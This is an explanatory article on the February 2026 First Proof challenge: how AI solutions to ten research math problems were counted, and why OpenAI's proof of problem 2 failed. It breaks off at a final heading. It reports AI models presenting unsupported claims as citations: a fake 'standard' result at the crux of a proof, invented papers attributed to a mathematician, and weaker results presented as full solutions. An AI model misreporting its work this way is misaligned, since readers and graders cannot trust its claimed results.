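# How many First Proof problems did AI solve? The grading disputes of February 2026

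## What did First Proof ask, and what did it count as a solution?

The First Proof project tests whether artificial intelligence can solve problems from current mathematical research. Its first round began on February 5, 2026, when eleven mathematicians published ten problems that had come up in their own work. They had solved all ten but kept the solutions off the internet, and they invited anyone with an AI system to try the problems before the answers came out on February 13. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part, along with academics and amateurs. The organisers did not grade the attempts. Several parties made their own counts of how many problems were solved, and those counts differ.

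### Who set the problems, and why

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University started the project and led it with Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin and Lauren Williams of Harvard. The other seven organisers were Andrew Blumberg, Martin Hairer, Joe Kileel, Tamara Kolda, Paul Nelson, Daniel Spielman and Shmuel Weinberger. Hairer holds a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the paper that announced the problems, states that the organisers received no funding for the project's design or implementation, and that none of them worked or consulted for an AI company while it ran.

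That independence was a large part of First Proof's purpose. In *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026), Spielman complained that people at the companies write almost all the papers about using language models for mathematics, and said, "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement." Abouzaid said in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that companies favour results an automated system can score, and that they often recast research questions into forms current technology can answer. Companies had also been paying mathematicians around $5,000 a problem to write test questions. According to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times interview, Abouzaid turned down one such invitation in April 2025 because he thought the effort should be independent and public.

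The organisers had somewhat different aims. Hairer told the Harvard Gazette that he wanted to counter the story that "math has been solved". Blumberg, in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), said the group did not see its relationship with AI as adversarial and wanted an honest account of what the systems can do.

The existing tests had drawbacks. Most used contest questions, which have little in common with research. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished expert-level problems, comes closer, but its answers are all integers or symbolic expressions so that a program can check them. OpenAI also funded it and has access to some of its problems and solutions. RealMath, which collects questions from recent papers, also requires a short final answer. IMProofBench requires proofs and relies on human experts to verify them fully, but its problems are private.

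Another difficulty was telling whether a model had produced a proof itself or found an existing one. Language models are very good at finding old results, including forgotten ones, and a retrieved proof can pass for an original. Howlett reported that a recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math had turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

### How they chose the ten

To address this, the organisers used questions that a mathematician had met and solved during research but had not yet posted online. Because the answers were not on the internet, the AI systems could be allowed to search it freely. Such questions are scarce. The organisers estimated that a typical mathematician might create and address a few a year.

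The group met in Berkeley in early December 2025 to assemble candidate problems. Over a few weeks they tried roughly 20 on publicly available AI models, namely Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro, and GPT-5.2 Pro once it came out. They tried more than ten to find the boundary between what the models could and could not solve.

A candidate problem had to meet four conditions. The trial must not turn up an existing answer that the authors had missed. The model had to be able to reformulate the question in its own language from a one-page statement. The authors had to agree to release a human proof of about five pages or less, on schedule. No organiser could supply more than one problem, and all eleven except Ward supplied one.

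The five-page limit was meant to accommodate AI systems. Abouzaid said in the New York Times interview that companies cap the length of a response because its quality degrades beyond a certain point. The organisers also avoided questions involving pictures, which AI systems were notoriously bad at. Testing candidate questions could leak them, so the organisers switched off the option that lets companies train on user data. They noted that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

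On February 4 and 5 the organisers ran the final problems through ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. They meant these as one-shot tests, in which the system gets each problem once and its first answer is final. One of their two prompts included an instruction not to search the web. The tests produced correct proofs for two of the ten problems, and the organisers expected that a longer back-and-forth would have produced better answers.

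The organisers published the problems on February 5 and posted their own solutions in encrypted form, which kept the answers secret and fixed them in advance. They released the answers at 11:59 pm Pacific time on February 13. Google DeepMind emailed its solutions to the organisers at 11:07 that night and made them public on February 18. OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight, one minute after the deadline, and a written account on February 20. So nearly all the public checking of the companies' proofs happened after the official answers were out.

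### Lemmas, proofs and the need for a grader

Most of the ten problems are lemmas, the smaller results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) gives the simple example of proving that seven is bigger than three by first proving that seven is bigger than five, and then that five is bigger than three. Mathematicians rarely publish lemmas on their own, and the organisers conceded that many of the ten were not important enough to publish that way.

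The problems were still hard. Kolda wrote in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that solving them would normally take at least a graduate student with specialized knowledge. At least one, problem 7, was harder than that. It had appeared as an open question in a 2023 book by Weinberger before he and two co-authors settled it.

Problem 6, which Spielman contributed, is among the easier ones to state. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some pairs of them. Suppose each point is given a number, and the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends of each edge is added up over all edges. A subset S of the points is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers, the edges with both ends in S contribute at most a fraction ε of that total. (Spielman stated this with matrices, but the two definitions are equivalent.) The problem asks whether there is a constant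 c > 0 such that every graph with n points, for every ε between 0 and 1, has an ε-light subset of at least cεn points.

Eight of the ten problems can be answered yes or no. A guess would be right half the time, so the organisers wanted the argument behind the answer. Problem 5 asks for a definition and a theorem about it, and problem 10 asks for an algorithm and an analysis of its computational complexity.

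A program can check a numerical answer by comparing it with the correct one, but a proof needs an expert grader to follow each step and decide whether it holds. In principle this could be mechanical, because a proof is formally defined as a sequence of deductions from axioms according to fixed rules. Schleicher gives this definition in *What is a Mathematical Proof?* but calls it "idealistic". Working mathematicians skip steps that specialists find routine and rely on theorems that others have proved. Only someone who knows the area can judge whether a skipped step really is routine.

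Even specialists sometimes misjudge proofs. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses some that the mathematical community accepted but that turned out to be fundamentally flawed. The organisers' own solutions were of limited help to a grader, because a valid proof can differ from the official one.

AI output made the job harder. Hairer said in the New York Times interview that the models tended to give a lot of detail on the easy parts and very little at the crux. He compared some of the results to a paper by a bad undergraduate who knows where to start and where to end, wanders in between, and at some point writes "and therefore" and prays.

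### What counted as an AI system

Anyone could take part, with any system. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model, which *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as still in training during the week of the challenge. Because the model was not public, outsiders could not check its performance by giving it the problems themselves, and had only OpenAI's account of what happened.

Many participants built scaffolds, software that runs a model many times, so that one run proposes a proof, others look for mistakes, and the model tries again. Google DeepMind's entry, Aletheia, is a scaffold built on Gemini Deep Think. One part generates a candidate proof and another verifies it, and the system can return "No solution found" when no proof passes. A scaffold can use far more computation than a single chat, but no person intervenes while it works, so its output can still count as the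 AI's own.

### The definition of a solution

On the FAQ page of the project's website, the organisers wrote that an AI model has answered a question if it can produce "in an autonomous way" a proof that meets "the levels of rigor and scholarship prevailing in the mathematics literature". Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) quoted this standard in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, their report on Google DeepMind's attempt.

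Under First Proof's definition of an autonomous solution, the AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea or content, or for help in isolating the core of the problem. The last condition rules out pointing the AI to the hard step, which is a large part of what a supervisor does for a student, even if the person offers no idea for getting past it. The definition does not mention telling a model to try again, asking it to explain a step, or picking the best of several attempts. Feng and colleagues noticed these gaps and concluded that the wording did not seem to forbid human selection among attempts, although in their view selection offers a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with AI capability.

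The standard of rigor is the unwritten one that journals use. Referees apply it case by case, usually over more than one draft, asking for missing arguments that the author then supplies. An AI proof produced in one go has not been through this revision, so a grader must decide whether to judge the text as it stands or as it might look after revision. The definition does not specify which.

"Scholarship" covers the credit a proof gives to earlier work. The organisers said citations should include precise statement numbers and point to peer-reviewed journal articles or to preprints on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers ahead of publication. A proof could meet this standard by citing a real result, such as Theorem 4.2 of a particular paper, but not by appealing to "a standard theorem".

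Williams told the Harvard Gazette that AI systems had answered her questions by citing papers under her name that she never wrote. The proviso helps with this problem because a grader can look up a numbered statement. Taken literally, though, it is stricter than usual practice in the literature, since it would rule out citing a textbook, which mathematicians do all the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that many of Aletheia's solutions did not meet this requirement, but argued that they met the citation standards mathematicians actually follow.

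### What the organisers left out

Nobody had the job of applying the definition. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they had specified no formal grading scheme, and that their list "should not be considered a benchmark in its current form". They said that ten questions were too few for a benchmark and that assessing the answers would take human experts. They hoped to learn from the public how to run a stricter test, including how to grade the answers. The name reflects this early stage, since in baking the first proof is when the whole batch of dough ferments before being shaped into loaves.

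First Proof had no panel of referees and no entry procedure. Participants should "ideally" share a complete transcript of their exchange with the AI, but this was not required. In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* that they "did not enforce rules for how the community should engage with the problems". They listed the autonomy of the first-round systems as "not verified", and described the verdicts on correctness as an informal community consensus, which formed in discussions on the chat platform Zulip. They recruited referees for later rounds.

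They seem not to have foreseen how much the result would matter. Abouzaid told a reporter that they had not expected so much activity, and that he was especially surprised by how much work the AI companies put in (Howlett 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

People have since disagreed about whether the first round had rules. Howlett wrote that the rules disallowed human mathematical input, and the host of the blog that carried Kolda's essay called OpenAI's human input "strictly against the rules". Feng and colleagues described the challenge as a trial "without clearly defined rules". Howlett and the host are right that the definition plainly excludes human mathematical ideas, but it doesn't address lesser kinds of help, and no one was checking for either.

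Anyone counting the solved problems therefore had to answer four questions for themselves. Is the proof correct, and who is competent to judge that? How much can a person help, by prompting or by choosing among attempts, before the proof no longer counts as the AI's? How many gaps can it have if an expert could fill them? Does it count if its main idea had already been published?

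## How many problems did each party say AI had solved?

In the weeks after the answers came out, people variously reported that AI had solved two, five, six or eight of the ten problems. Each figure has a traceable source, but the sources counted different things.

### The organisers' tests: two

The count of two comes from the organisers' own tests, which covered only ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. In the first of two prompts, the organisers told the model that this was a research-level question with an answer that "might not appear on the internet". They asked for its best effort at a complete answer, written in LaTeX (the typesetting system mathematicians use) to the mathematical literature's standards of rigor and scholarship. In the second prompt, they made the same request but left out the remark about the internet and added "Do not use web search, but instead try to reason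 through the answer" at the end.

Two models, each run with two prompts, produced up to four answers per problem. Each problem's author then commented on the best ones, and Abouzaid and colleagues released the comments with the official solutions. Kileel called the best answer to problem 9 "essentially correct". Kolda thought the best answer to problem 10 was better than her own because its algorithm needed less computation. The other eight problems' authors did not accept any answer as a correct proof.

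So although each query was one-shot, the score of two comes from picking the best of several answers. For problem 9, some of the other answers wrongly concluded that the algebraic relations in question do not exist. Someone who asked once and had no expert to pick out the good answer could easily have ended up with a wrong one.

Some failed answers were closer to correct than others. For problem 5, Blumberg found that both models had stated the definition and the theorem essentially correctly, but had sketched or slightly garbled parts of the proof. For problem 8, Abouzaid found errors that he thought a lot of extra computation could repair. By contrast, ChatGPT wrote that it could not solve problem 6, and instead gave a correct but much weaker result, that the constant c can't be larger than 1/2 if it exists.

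The organisers kept using this figure after the companies announced higher ones. Kolda's essay appeared the day after OpenAI's written account. It mentions that companies and individuals had shared attempts, but gives only one score, the 2 out of 10 from the organisers' tests.

### OpenAI: six, then five

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the company's first count on social media. He said that six of the ten solutions "have a high chance of being correct" (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). The six solutions were for problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

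Accounts differ on the timing because OpenAI announced its claim of six before the official answers came out and shared its proofs just after. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, dates the announcement to February 13, while Howlett wrote that OpenAI posted its work on Saturday, February 14. The ID number of a post on X encodes the time of posting, and Pachocki's gives 7:43 pm Pacific time on February 13, over four hours before the organisers released their solutions. OpenAI shared the proofs at midnight, one minute after that release, which would not have been enough time to rewrite them.

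OpenAI soon reduced its count from six to five. Howlett's article of February 14 already mentions mathematicians pointing to possible holes in at least one of the proofs. By February 16 Harvey was reporting that Pachocki had "walked one back". In its written account of February 20, OpenAI said it now believed its proof for problem 2 was incorrect.

OpenAI's account was more cautious than most coverage of it. The company wrote that "at least five" of its attempts (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct, and that several others were still under review. It had posted attempts at all ten problems, so the others were 1, 3, 7 and 8. No later count added any of these to OpenAI's total.

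James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, first tried the problems on the weekend after their release, using the model that was still in training. It could already solve problems 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had solved. As training continued, it solved at least three more "in our estimation", including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. OpenAI suggested that an academic department with the right expertise could conceivably solve many of the ten in a week.

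OpenAI's list has mostly survived later scrutiny, though the evidence is better for some problems than for others. In June, Sun, an independent researcher, built an AI system for checking proofs and tested it on proofs with known verdicts (*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, 2026). Sun classed OpenAI's proofs of problems 4 and 6 as valid, citing a "definitive consensus" among mathematicians discussing them on Zulip and elsewhere, and classed its proof of problem 2 as flawed. His test set does not include OpenAI's proof of problem 5. The best evidence for that proof is Howlett's remark on Scientific American's podcast that the five remaining proofs "seem to have held up". Howlett is a reporter summarizing what mathematicians had told him or posted, so his remark is weaker evidence than a named specialist's verdict.

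### Google DeepMind: six

Google DeepMind also counted six, but a different six: problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Its team emailed the proofs to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, along with a first estimate of which were correct. The team did not have internal permission to publish them that early, but Abouzaid later confirmed publicly that they had arrived in time. Feng and colleagues posted the paper with the final count on February 24.

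In the email, the file for version A's solution to problem 10 mistakenly contained version B's, so version A's was missing. Experts accepted both solutions, so the error doesn't change the count.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind published the votes behind its count. Feng and colleagues asked at least two academic mathematicians about each problem, some of them partly affiliated with Google, and consulted more when the first ones felt unsure. A proof counted as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. The experts agreed unanimously on five of the problems and split five to two on problem 8. The paper's summary table gives the vote on problems 2 and 5 as four out of four, but its text gives three out of three for both. The table below uses the figures from the summary table. Both versions are unanimous, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the verdicts. Few experts judged each problem, and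 only two judged problem 10.

The score of six counts every problem solved by either version of Aletheia (best-of-2). Version A solved four problems (2, 5, 9 and 10), and version B solved five (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10) if one accepts the majority view on problem 8.

Neither version of Aletheia submitted anything for the remaining four problems. Each either returned "No solution found" or ran out of time, except that version B produced a proof for problem 3, which an automatic check by Gemini 3 Deep Think rejected as wrong. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* incorrectly reports that both companies posted answers to all ten problems.

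For a mathematician who wants to use such a system, the share of its proofs that are correct is arguably as important as the number of problems it solves. OpenAI posted ten attempts and stood behind five. Aletheia offered proofs for six problems, and a majority of the experts accepted at least one proof for each. Of its twelve proofs, one had a critical flaw, one was inadequate and one was based on a misreading of the question. Someone checking Aletheia's proofs would still have wasted much less time than someone checking OpenAI's.

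### Everyone else: two or three

Scientific American reported that groups of amateurs and professional mathematicians had built scaffolds out of public models, and that together they solved just one problem beyond the organisers' two. The article did not identify that problem. On the podcast, Howlett credited the online community with only problems 9 and 10.

Althofer and Wolz (2026) had several AI systems pass the problems back and forth. They concluded in *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition* that, as they had expected, "most of the answers were not fully satisfying".

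At least one claim was much bolder. *Lean 4 Formal Verification of 8/10 #1stProof Problems* (2026), a preprint from the National University of Singapore dated February 13, claims complete proofs from a pipeline of AI and humans, with only partial results for problems 4 and 6. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. The preprint's eight problems differ from the eight that later became the common count, because they would have to include problems 1 and 3, which neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind claimed to have solved.

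The companies' total looks much larger than the public's three. Scientific American wrote in June that the companies' "opaque, internal efforts" had vastly outperformed their public models. Its earlier article had suggested that the companies might have used better unreleased models, better scaffolds, or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

Aletheia gives some evidence for the second explanation. Version A solved four problems with no human intervention, using the same base model as the February 2026 release of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which anyone with a subscription could use. When the organisers asked Deep Think directly, possibly using a different version, it solved two at most. So at least part of the gap probably comes from the software around the model and the amount of computation used. The same comparison can't be made for OpenAI's unreleased model.

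### Putting the lists together

The table sets the claims side by side. The last column gives the most recent verdict on the February proofs.

| Problem | Subject | Organisers' tests | OpenAI's claim | Google DeepMind's claim (experts in favour) | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shifting a measure from quantum field theory | Not solved | None | None | No accepted AI proof |
| 2 | Integrals in representation theory | Not solved | Solved; later withdrawn | Solved (4 of 4) | Aletheia's proofs accepted; OpenAI's wrong |
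| 3 | A Markov chain linked to special polynomials | Not solved | None | None | No accepted AI proof |
| 4 | An inequality about the roots of polynomials | Not solved | Solved | None | OpenAI's proof accepted |
| 5 | Slice filtrations in equivariant topology | Not solved | Solved | Solved (4 of 4) | Aletheia A's proof accepted; OpenAI's seems to have held up |
| 6 | Large ε-light subsets of graphs | Not solved | Solved | None | OpenAI's proof accepted |
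| 7 | Lattices as fundamental groups of manifolds | Not solved | None | Solved (3 of 3) | Aletheia B's proof accepted; Aletheia A's wrong |
| 8 | Smoothing polyhedral Lagrangian surfaces | Not solved | None | Solved (5 of 7) | Majority accept Aletheia B's proof; others find it incomplete |
| 9 | Algebraic relations among tensors | Solved | Solved | Solved (4 of 4) | Correct; close to a published theorem |
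| 10 | A faster algorithm for fitting incomplete tensors | Solved | Solved | Solved (2 of 2) | Correct; main idea already in print |

Most of the "accepted" entries for Aletheia come from DeepMind's own panel. Sun lists the same proofs as valid, including the disputed one for problem 8, but he took those labels from DeepMind's paper, so his list is not an independent assessment of them.

OpenAI's final list is problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and DeepMind's is problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Both lists include 5, 9 and 10. The "eight" comes from combining the lists, which together cover every problem except 1 and 3.

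The combined total was also eight before OpenAI reduced its claim from six problems to five. OpenAI's original list shared four problems with DeepMind's list of six, which gives 6 + 6 − 4 = 8. Problem 2 still counted after OpenAI withdrew its claim because Aletheia had its own proof.

Problem 5 would also stay in the pool if OpenAI's proof were rejected, because Aletheia's proof would still count. The other five of the eight that lack a second proof are problems 4 and 6, which depend on OpenAI, and problems 2, 7 and 8, which depend on DeepMind. Rejecting problem 8, as the minority did, lowers the total to seven. Accepting problem 8 but disqualifying OpenAI because its staff guided the model lowers it to six, which is DeepMind's list. Rejecting problem 8 and disqualifying OpenAI leaves five.

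All four headline figures can be accurate when their meaning is specified. Public models solved two problems when asked directly. As of February 20, OpenAI still believed its internal model had solved five. Six can mean either OpenAI's first announcement or DeepMind's final count, so "six out of ten" is ambiguous without a name or date. Eight is the pooled count, which no single system reached. The best single entry, which was the better of two attempts, solved six.

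A pooled count is useful for showing how many of these problems at least one AI system could solve in February 2026, but it is a poor guide to what a mathematician would have got from any one system. It can also rise when another participant joins, even if the systems are no better.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved in First Proof, estimated that all the attempts together had solved six to eight problems, and told Scientific American "maybe eight". On February 14 he had said he expected two or three, but that forecast covered only "unambiguously correct solutions from publicly available models". Public models solved two or three problems, so the forecast was about right. The additional solutions came from the two companies. Litt later said, however, that the performance was higher than he had expected.

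### First reactions

Howlett opened his February 14 article by saying that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". He thought it was too soon to say how many problems AI had solved without human help, but clear that no model had come close to solving all ten. Most submissions looked to him like "very convincing nonsense".

The people he spoke to disagreed about how good this result was. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had recently used AI to solve one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, said that the models "seem to have struggled" and that he was "somewhat disappointed". Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were "in shock". He said, "These tools are coming to change mathematics, and it's happening now." Both comments appeared four days before Google DeepMind made its proofs public, when the visible evidence was the organisers'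 two correct answers and OpenAI's six claims, one of which was already in doubt.

Other outlets were less careful. Harvey's headline credited OpenAI with solving five "impossible" problems, although the organisers had solved all ten themselves. The body of his article was more measured, and it quoted Pachocki calling the effort a "chaotic sprint" with a methodology that "leaves a lot to be desired". The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reported OpenAI's claim that it "may have" solved the same five, and complained of "rule-breaking human prompting". In April, InfoQ (2026) wrote that experts had judged "6 of the 10 proposed solutions" publishable after minor revisions. Aletheia had proposed solutions to only six problems and abstained on the other four, so this wording wrongly implies that four of its solutions failed.

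Opinion seems to have become more favourable after DeepMind released its results and people had checked more of the proofs. By the time the organisers announced their second round, Scientific American was calling the first round's results "surprising". Williams said the group was "quite impressed with how the AI models did". She was surprised that OpenAI's model and Aletheia each solved several problems that the other could not.

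Mathematicians also differed over the quality of the correct proofs. Abouzaid told Howlett that the ones he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". Howlett later explained the remark on the podcast, saying that mathematicians often invent a new concept that makes a problem easier, whereas the AI systems tended to persist with existing tools. But he also knew of one exception, a proof that several mathematicians had reviewed and found correct and "quite beautiful", using an approach they said they would never have thought of.

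Litt was impressed by the successes but said that in getting their eight or so solutions, the models "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

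## Why did OpenAI withdraw its claim on problem 2?

OpenAI's claim to have solved problem 2 is the only one it later withdrew. Three AI systems tried the problem. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave a wrong proof, and the problem's author explained where it failed. OpenAI's internal model gave a proof that the company believed for a few days at most. Aletheia gave a proof that experts accepted.

### What the problem asks

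Paul Nelson of Aarhus University contributed problem 2, which is in representation theory. Mathematicians in this field study a group by letting its elements act as linear transformations of a space. The problem involves two groups, the invertible n × n matrices and the invertible (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrices. Number theorists compare a representation of the larger group with one of the smaller group by taking a function from each, multiplying them and integrating the product. If the integral is zero, that choice of functions gives no information about the pair.

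Nelson asked whether one can fix a single function W from a representation of the larger group so that, for every representation π of the smaller group, some function V from π makes the integral nonzero. V can depend on π, but W must be the same for every π. Such a W does exist.

In the exact statement, which Abouzaid and colleagues printed in the announcement, the matrices have entries in a non-archimedean local field, such as the 5-adic numbers. These extend the rational numbers, and a 5-adic number is small when a high power of 5 divides it. The argument is the same for the other fields but easier to follow with the 5-adic numbers.

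The statement also uses a function ψ that turns sums into products, so that ψ(x + y) = ψ(x)ψ(y). Its values are complex numbers of absolute value 1, and it equals 1 on the 5-adic integers. For example, one can take ψ(2/5) = e^(4πi/5). Both representations are "irreducible", meaning they contain no smaller ones, and "generic", meaning mathematicians can write their elements as functions on the group that follow a fixed rule involving ψ.

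Each π has a conductor, which measures how complicated it is. Over the 5-adic numbers the conductor is a power of 5, say 5^c, and c = 0 is the simplest case. Q is 1 divided by the conductor, up to a factor that 5 does not divide. The matrix u_Q is the identity matrix of size n + 1 with Q placed directly above the bottom-right corner. The solver needs a W such that, for every π, some V makes the integral

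∫ W(diag(g, 1) u_Q) V(g) |det g|^(s − 1/2) dg

finite and nonzero for every complex number s. Here g runs over the smaller group, and diag(g, 1) is g with an extra 1 in the bottom-right corner to bring it up to size. W itself never changes, but u_Q shifts it by an amount that depends on the conductor of π. The problem allows no other adjustment of W to π.

### Why the order of the choices matters

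Problem 2 asks for a single W that works for every π. Nelson commented that if W may depend on π, "the problem is much easier and the solution is well-known". Changing the order of "there is" and "for every" changes the problem, just as it turns the true statement "for every number there is a larger number" into the false statement "there is a number larger than every number".

The AI systems often missed this. In some of the organisers' trial runs, the model built a W that depended on π, and it noted in only some of those cases that it had solved a weaker problem. Another team made the same mistake, according to ChatGPT's comparison of the team's work with the official solutions, posted on Althofer's website.

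The case n = 1 illustrates the difference. The smaller group is the nonzero 5-adic numbers under multiplication, and π is a character χ, a function with χ(gh) = χ(g)χ(h). V must be a constant multiple of χ, so the solver can choose only the constant, but can prescribe the values of W on this group almost freely. The integral adds up the value of W at g times χ(g) times ψ(−Qg).

Let χ be the quadratic character modulo 5. It equals 1 on numbers that leave remainder 1 or 4 when divided by 5, and −1 on those that leave 2 or 3. Its conductor is 5, so Q = 1/5. In the easy version, the solver knows χ before choosing W, and can let W equal 1 on numbers with remainder 1 and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then e^(−2πi/5), which is not zero, as required.

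But this W fails against other characters. Of the 20 characters modulo 25, 16 have conductor 25. For those, Q = 1/25, and the integral adds the terms for the remainders 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 modulo 25. For 12 of the 16 characters, the five terms are evenly spaced around a circle and sum to zero. Choosing a different V can't help, because every V is a multiple of χ.

A better choice is to let W equal 1 on the 5-adic integers not divisible by 5, and 0 elsewhere. This W works for every χ, but it produces a sum of several different terms, and the solver must show that they don't cancel.

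### Where ChatGPT 5.2 Pro went wrong

ChatGPT's best attempt in the organisers' tests found a suitable W, the counterpart of this better choice for larger n. Let K be the group of n-by-n matrices whose entries are 5-adic integers and whose inverses also have 5-adic integer entries. With the right W, only matrices in K contribute to the integral. Their determinants have absolute value 1, so the factor containing s disappears. What remains is

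∫ V(g) ψ(−Q g_nn) dg, taken over K,

where g_nn is the bottom-right entry of g. Nelson's own solution makes the same reduction. The solver still has to find a V for which this integral is not zero, and Nelson called that "the key point".

ChatGPT tried to choose V so that the product V(g)ψ(−Q g_nn) would have the same value wherever it was not zero. The integral would then be that value times a volume, which is obviously nonzero. Nelson explained that this strategy can't work, and that n = 1 already shows why. For the quadratic character modulo 5, the integral is a quarter of the sum

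e^(−2πi/5) − e^(−4πi/5) − e^(−6πi/5) + e^(−8πi/5) = 2cos 72° − 2cos 144° = √5.

The four terms, with their signs, are about 0.31 − 0.95i, 0.81 + 0.59i, 0.81 − 0.59i and 0.31 + 0.95i. All four are different, but they add up to about 2.24. Mathematicians call this a Gauss sum. For a character of conductor 5^c with c at least 1, the corresponding sum has absolute value √(5^c), so it is never zero. This depends on Q matching the conductor. With Q = 1, every value of ψ would be 1, and the sum would be 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

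For larger n the solver has more choice of V, but a similar obstacle remains. Multiplying g by a number z multiplies V(g) by a nonzero factor that depends only on z (the "central character" of π). So if V is nonzero at g, it is nonzero at every multiple zg. Multiplying by z also changes the bottom-right entry g_nn, so the solver can't choose a V that is nonzero only on a small set where ψ(−Q g_nn) is constant.

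ChatGPT's text got around this by claiming that such a V exists. To find the exact error, Nelson looked for the first claim about the support of V (the set where V is nonzero) that was stronger than what is generally true. He traced the error to what ChatGPT called the "standard Howe-vector existence result". He wrote that the support condition in that supposed result "never holds" because it contradicts the fact that V has a central character.

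The proof's opening is competent and includes the same reduction as the official solution. The error is at the one hard step, where the proof relies on a false claim with a name that sounds like a citation. The organisers' rule that citations should include precise statement numbers is useful here, because no correct paper could contain a numbered theorem with this claim.

### What is known about OpenAI's error

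OpenAI's proof came from a different model and may have had a different error. Nelson's comments don't show whether it did, because they cover only the public models and the organisers released the comments before OpenAI posted its proof.

In its February 20 account, OpenAI wrote that it had initially believed its attempt was "likely correct". It said it changed its mind because of the official commentary and "further community analysis". The account does not describe the mistake or name anyone who found it.

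The mention of the official commentary is a clue. Nelson warns in the comments about two errors, a W that depends on π and a V that is supposed to make the integrand constant. If OpenAI's proof contained either one, a specialist using the comments could have found it quickly. But this is a guess, because Nelson also identifies the step where all the difficulty lies, and that could have led readers to another error there.

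The possible holes that Howlett mentioned on February 14 were probably in OpenAI's proof for problem 2, since OpenAI withdrew no other. Pachocki had withdrawn the claim by February 16, so outside readers took less than three days, and perhaps less than one, to overturn a proof that the company had believed.

Later evidence is consistent with the withdrawal. Sun's checking system rejected OpenAI's proof, and a rejection counted as a success only if the system also identified a faulty step. This suggests that the proof contained a definite error rather than just lacking detail.

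### How Aletheia filled the gap

Aletheia's proof, which Feng and colleagues printed in full, starts with the same reduction to an integral over K. The difference is in how it handles V. ChatGPT wanted a V whose integral was visibly nonzero. Aletheia took one particular function and proved that at least one of its translates must work, without determining which. (A translate of a function V is a new function whose value at g is V(gh), for some fixed matrix h.)

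When c = 0, there is a standard V that equals 1 on all of K, and ψ(−Q g_nn) also equals 1 there. The integral is then the volume of K, which is positive.

When c is at least 1, Aletheia used a function V₀ called the newform of π, scaled to equal 1 at the identity matrix. Let K(c) be the group of matrices in K whose last row is (0, …, 0, 1) up to multiples of 5^c. Multiplying g on the right by a matrix from K(c) leaves V₀(g) unchanged. The group K(c − 1) is larger, because its condition on the last row is weaker. By a theorem of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika, π contains no nonzero function that is unchanged by all of K(c − 1). The proof depends on the conductor being minimal in this sense.

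Suppose, for contradiction, that every translate of V₀ by a matrix h in K gives an integral of zero. After a change of variables, translation leaves V₀(g) unchanged and replaces g_nn with the bottom-right entry of gh, which is the last row of g times the last column of h. So the value of ψ depends only on the last row of g modulo 5^c.

Aletheia therefore grouped the matrices in K by their last row modulo 5^c. For each possible row η, let H(η) be the integral of V₀ over the matrices with that last row. The Fourier transform breaks H into waves, each labelled by a vector. The last column of h can be any vector with at least one entry not divisible by 5, so the assumption means that the wave for every such vector has size zero.

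By Fourier inversion, H is a weighted sum of the remaining waves. Their labels are vectors whose entries are all divisible by 5, and these waves don't change when η shifts by a multiple of 5^(c − 1), so H doesn't change either.

This leads to two incompatible values for one sum. At the row (0, …, 0, 1), H equals the integral of V₀ over K(c). Since V₀ is 1 throughout K(c), this integral is the volume of K(c), which is positive. H has the same value after each of the 5^n shifts by multiples of 5^(c − 1), so these values sum to 5^n times that volume. But the sum is also the integral of V₀ over the larger group K(c − 1). That integral is the value at the identity of an average of translates of V₀, and K(c − 1) leaves the average unchanged. Because the conductor is minimal, the average must be zero, and so must the sum. This contradiction shows that the assumption was false, so some translate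 of V₀ has a nonzero integral.

For the quadratic character modulo 5, H has the values 0, 1, −1, −1 and 1 at the remainders 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, apart from a factor of 1/4. If every translate gave a zero integral, H would consist only of the constant wave and would have the same value at all five remainders. Its values differ, so at least one translate gives a nonzero integral.

ChatGPT planned to rule out any cancellation in the integral. Aletheia allowed for cancellation and showed that the integral can't cancel completely for every translate at once. To do so, it had to use the fact that Q matches the conductor exactly, which links the Fourier transform to the minimality of the conductor.

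Feng and colleagues called the solution "flawless" apart from two citations that lacked statement numbers. One supports the freedom to choose W, and the other supports the properties of the newform. Both refer to real results in papers from the early 1980s, and the team supplied the missing numbers. ChatGPT's wrong proof also relied on a supposedly standard result without a precise citation, so someone who didn't know the field would have had trouble telling which proof to trust.

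### What OpenAI's confidence was worth

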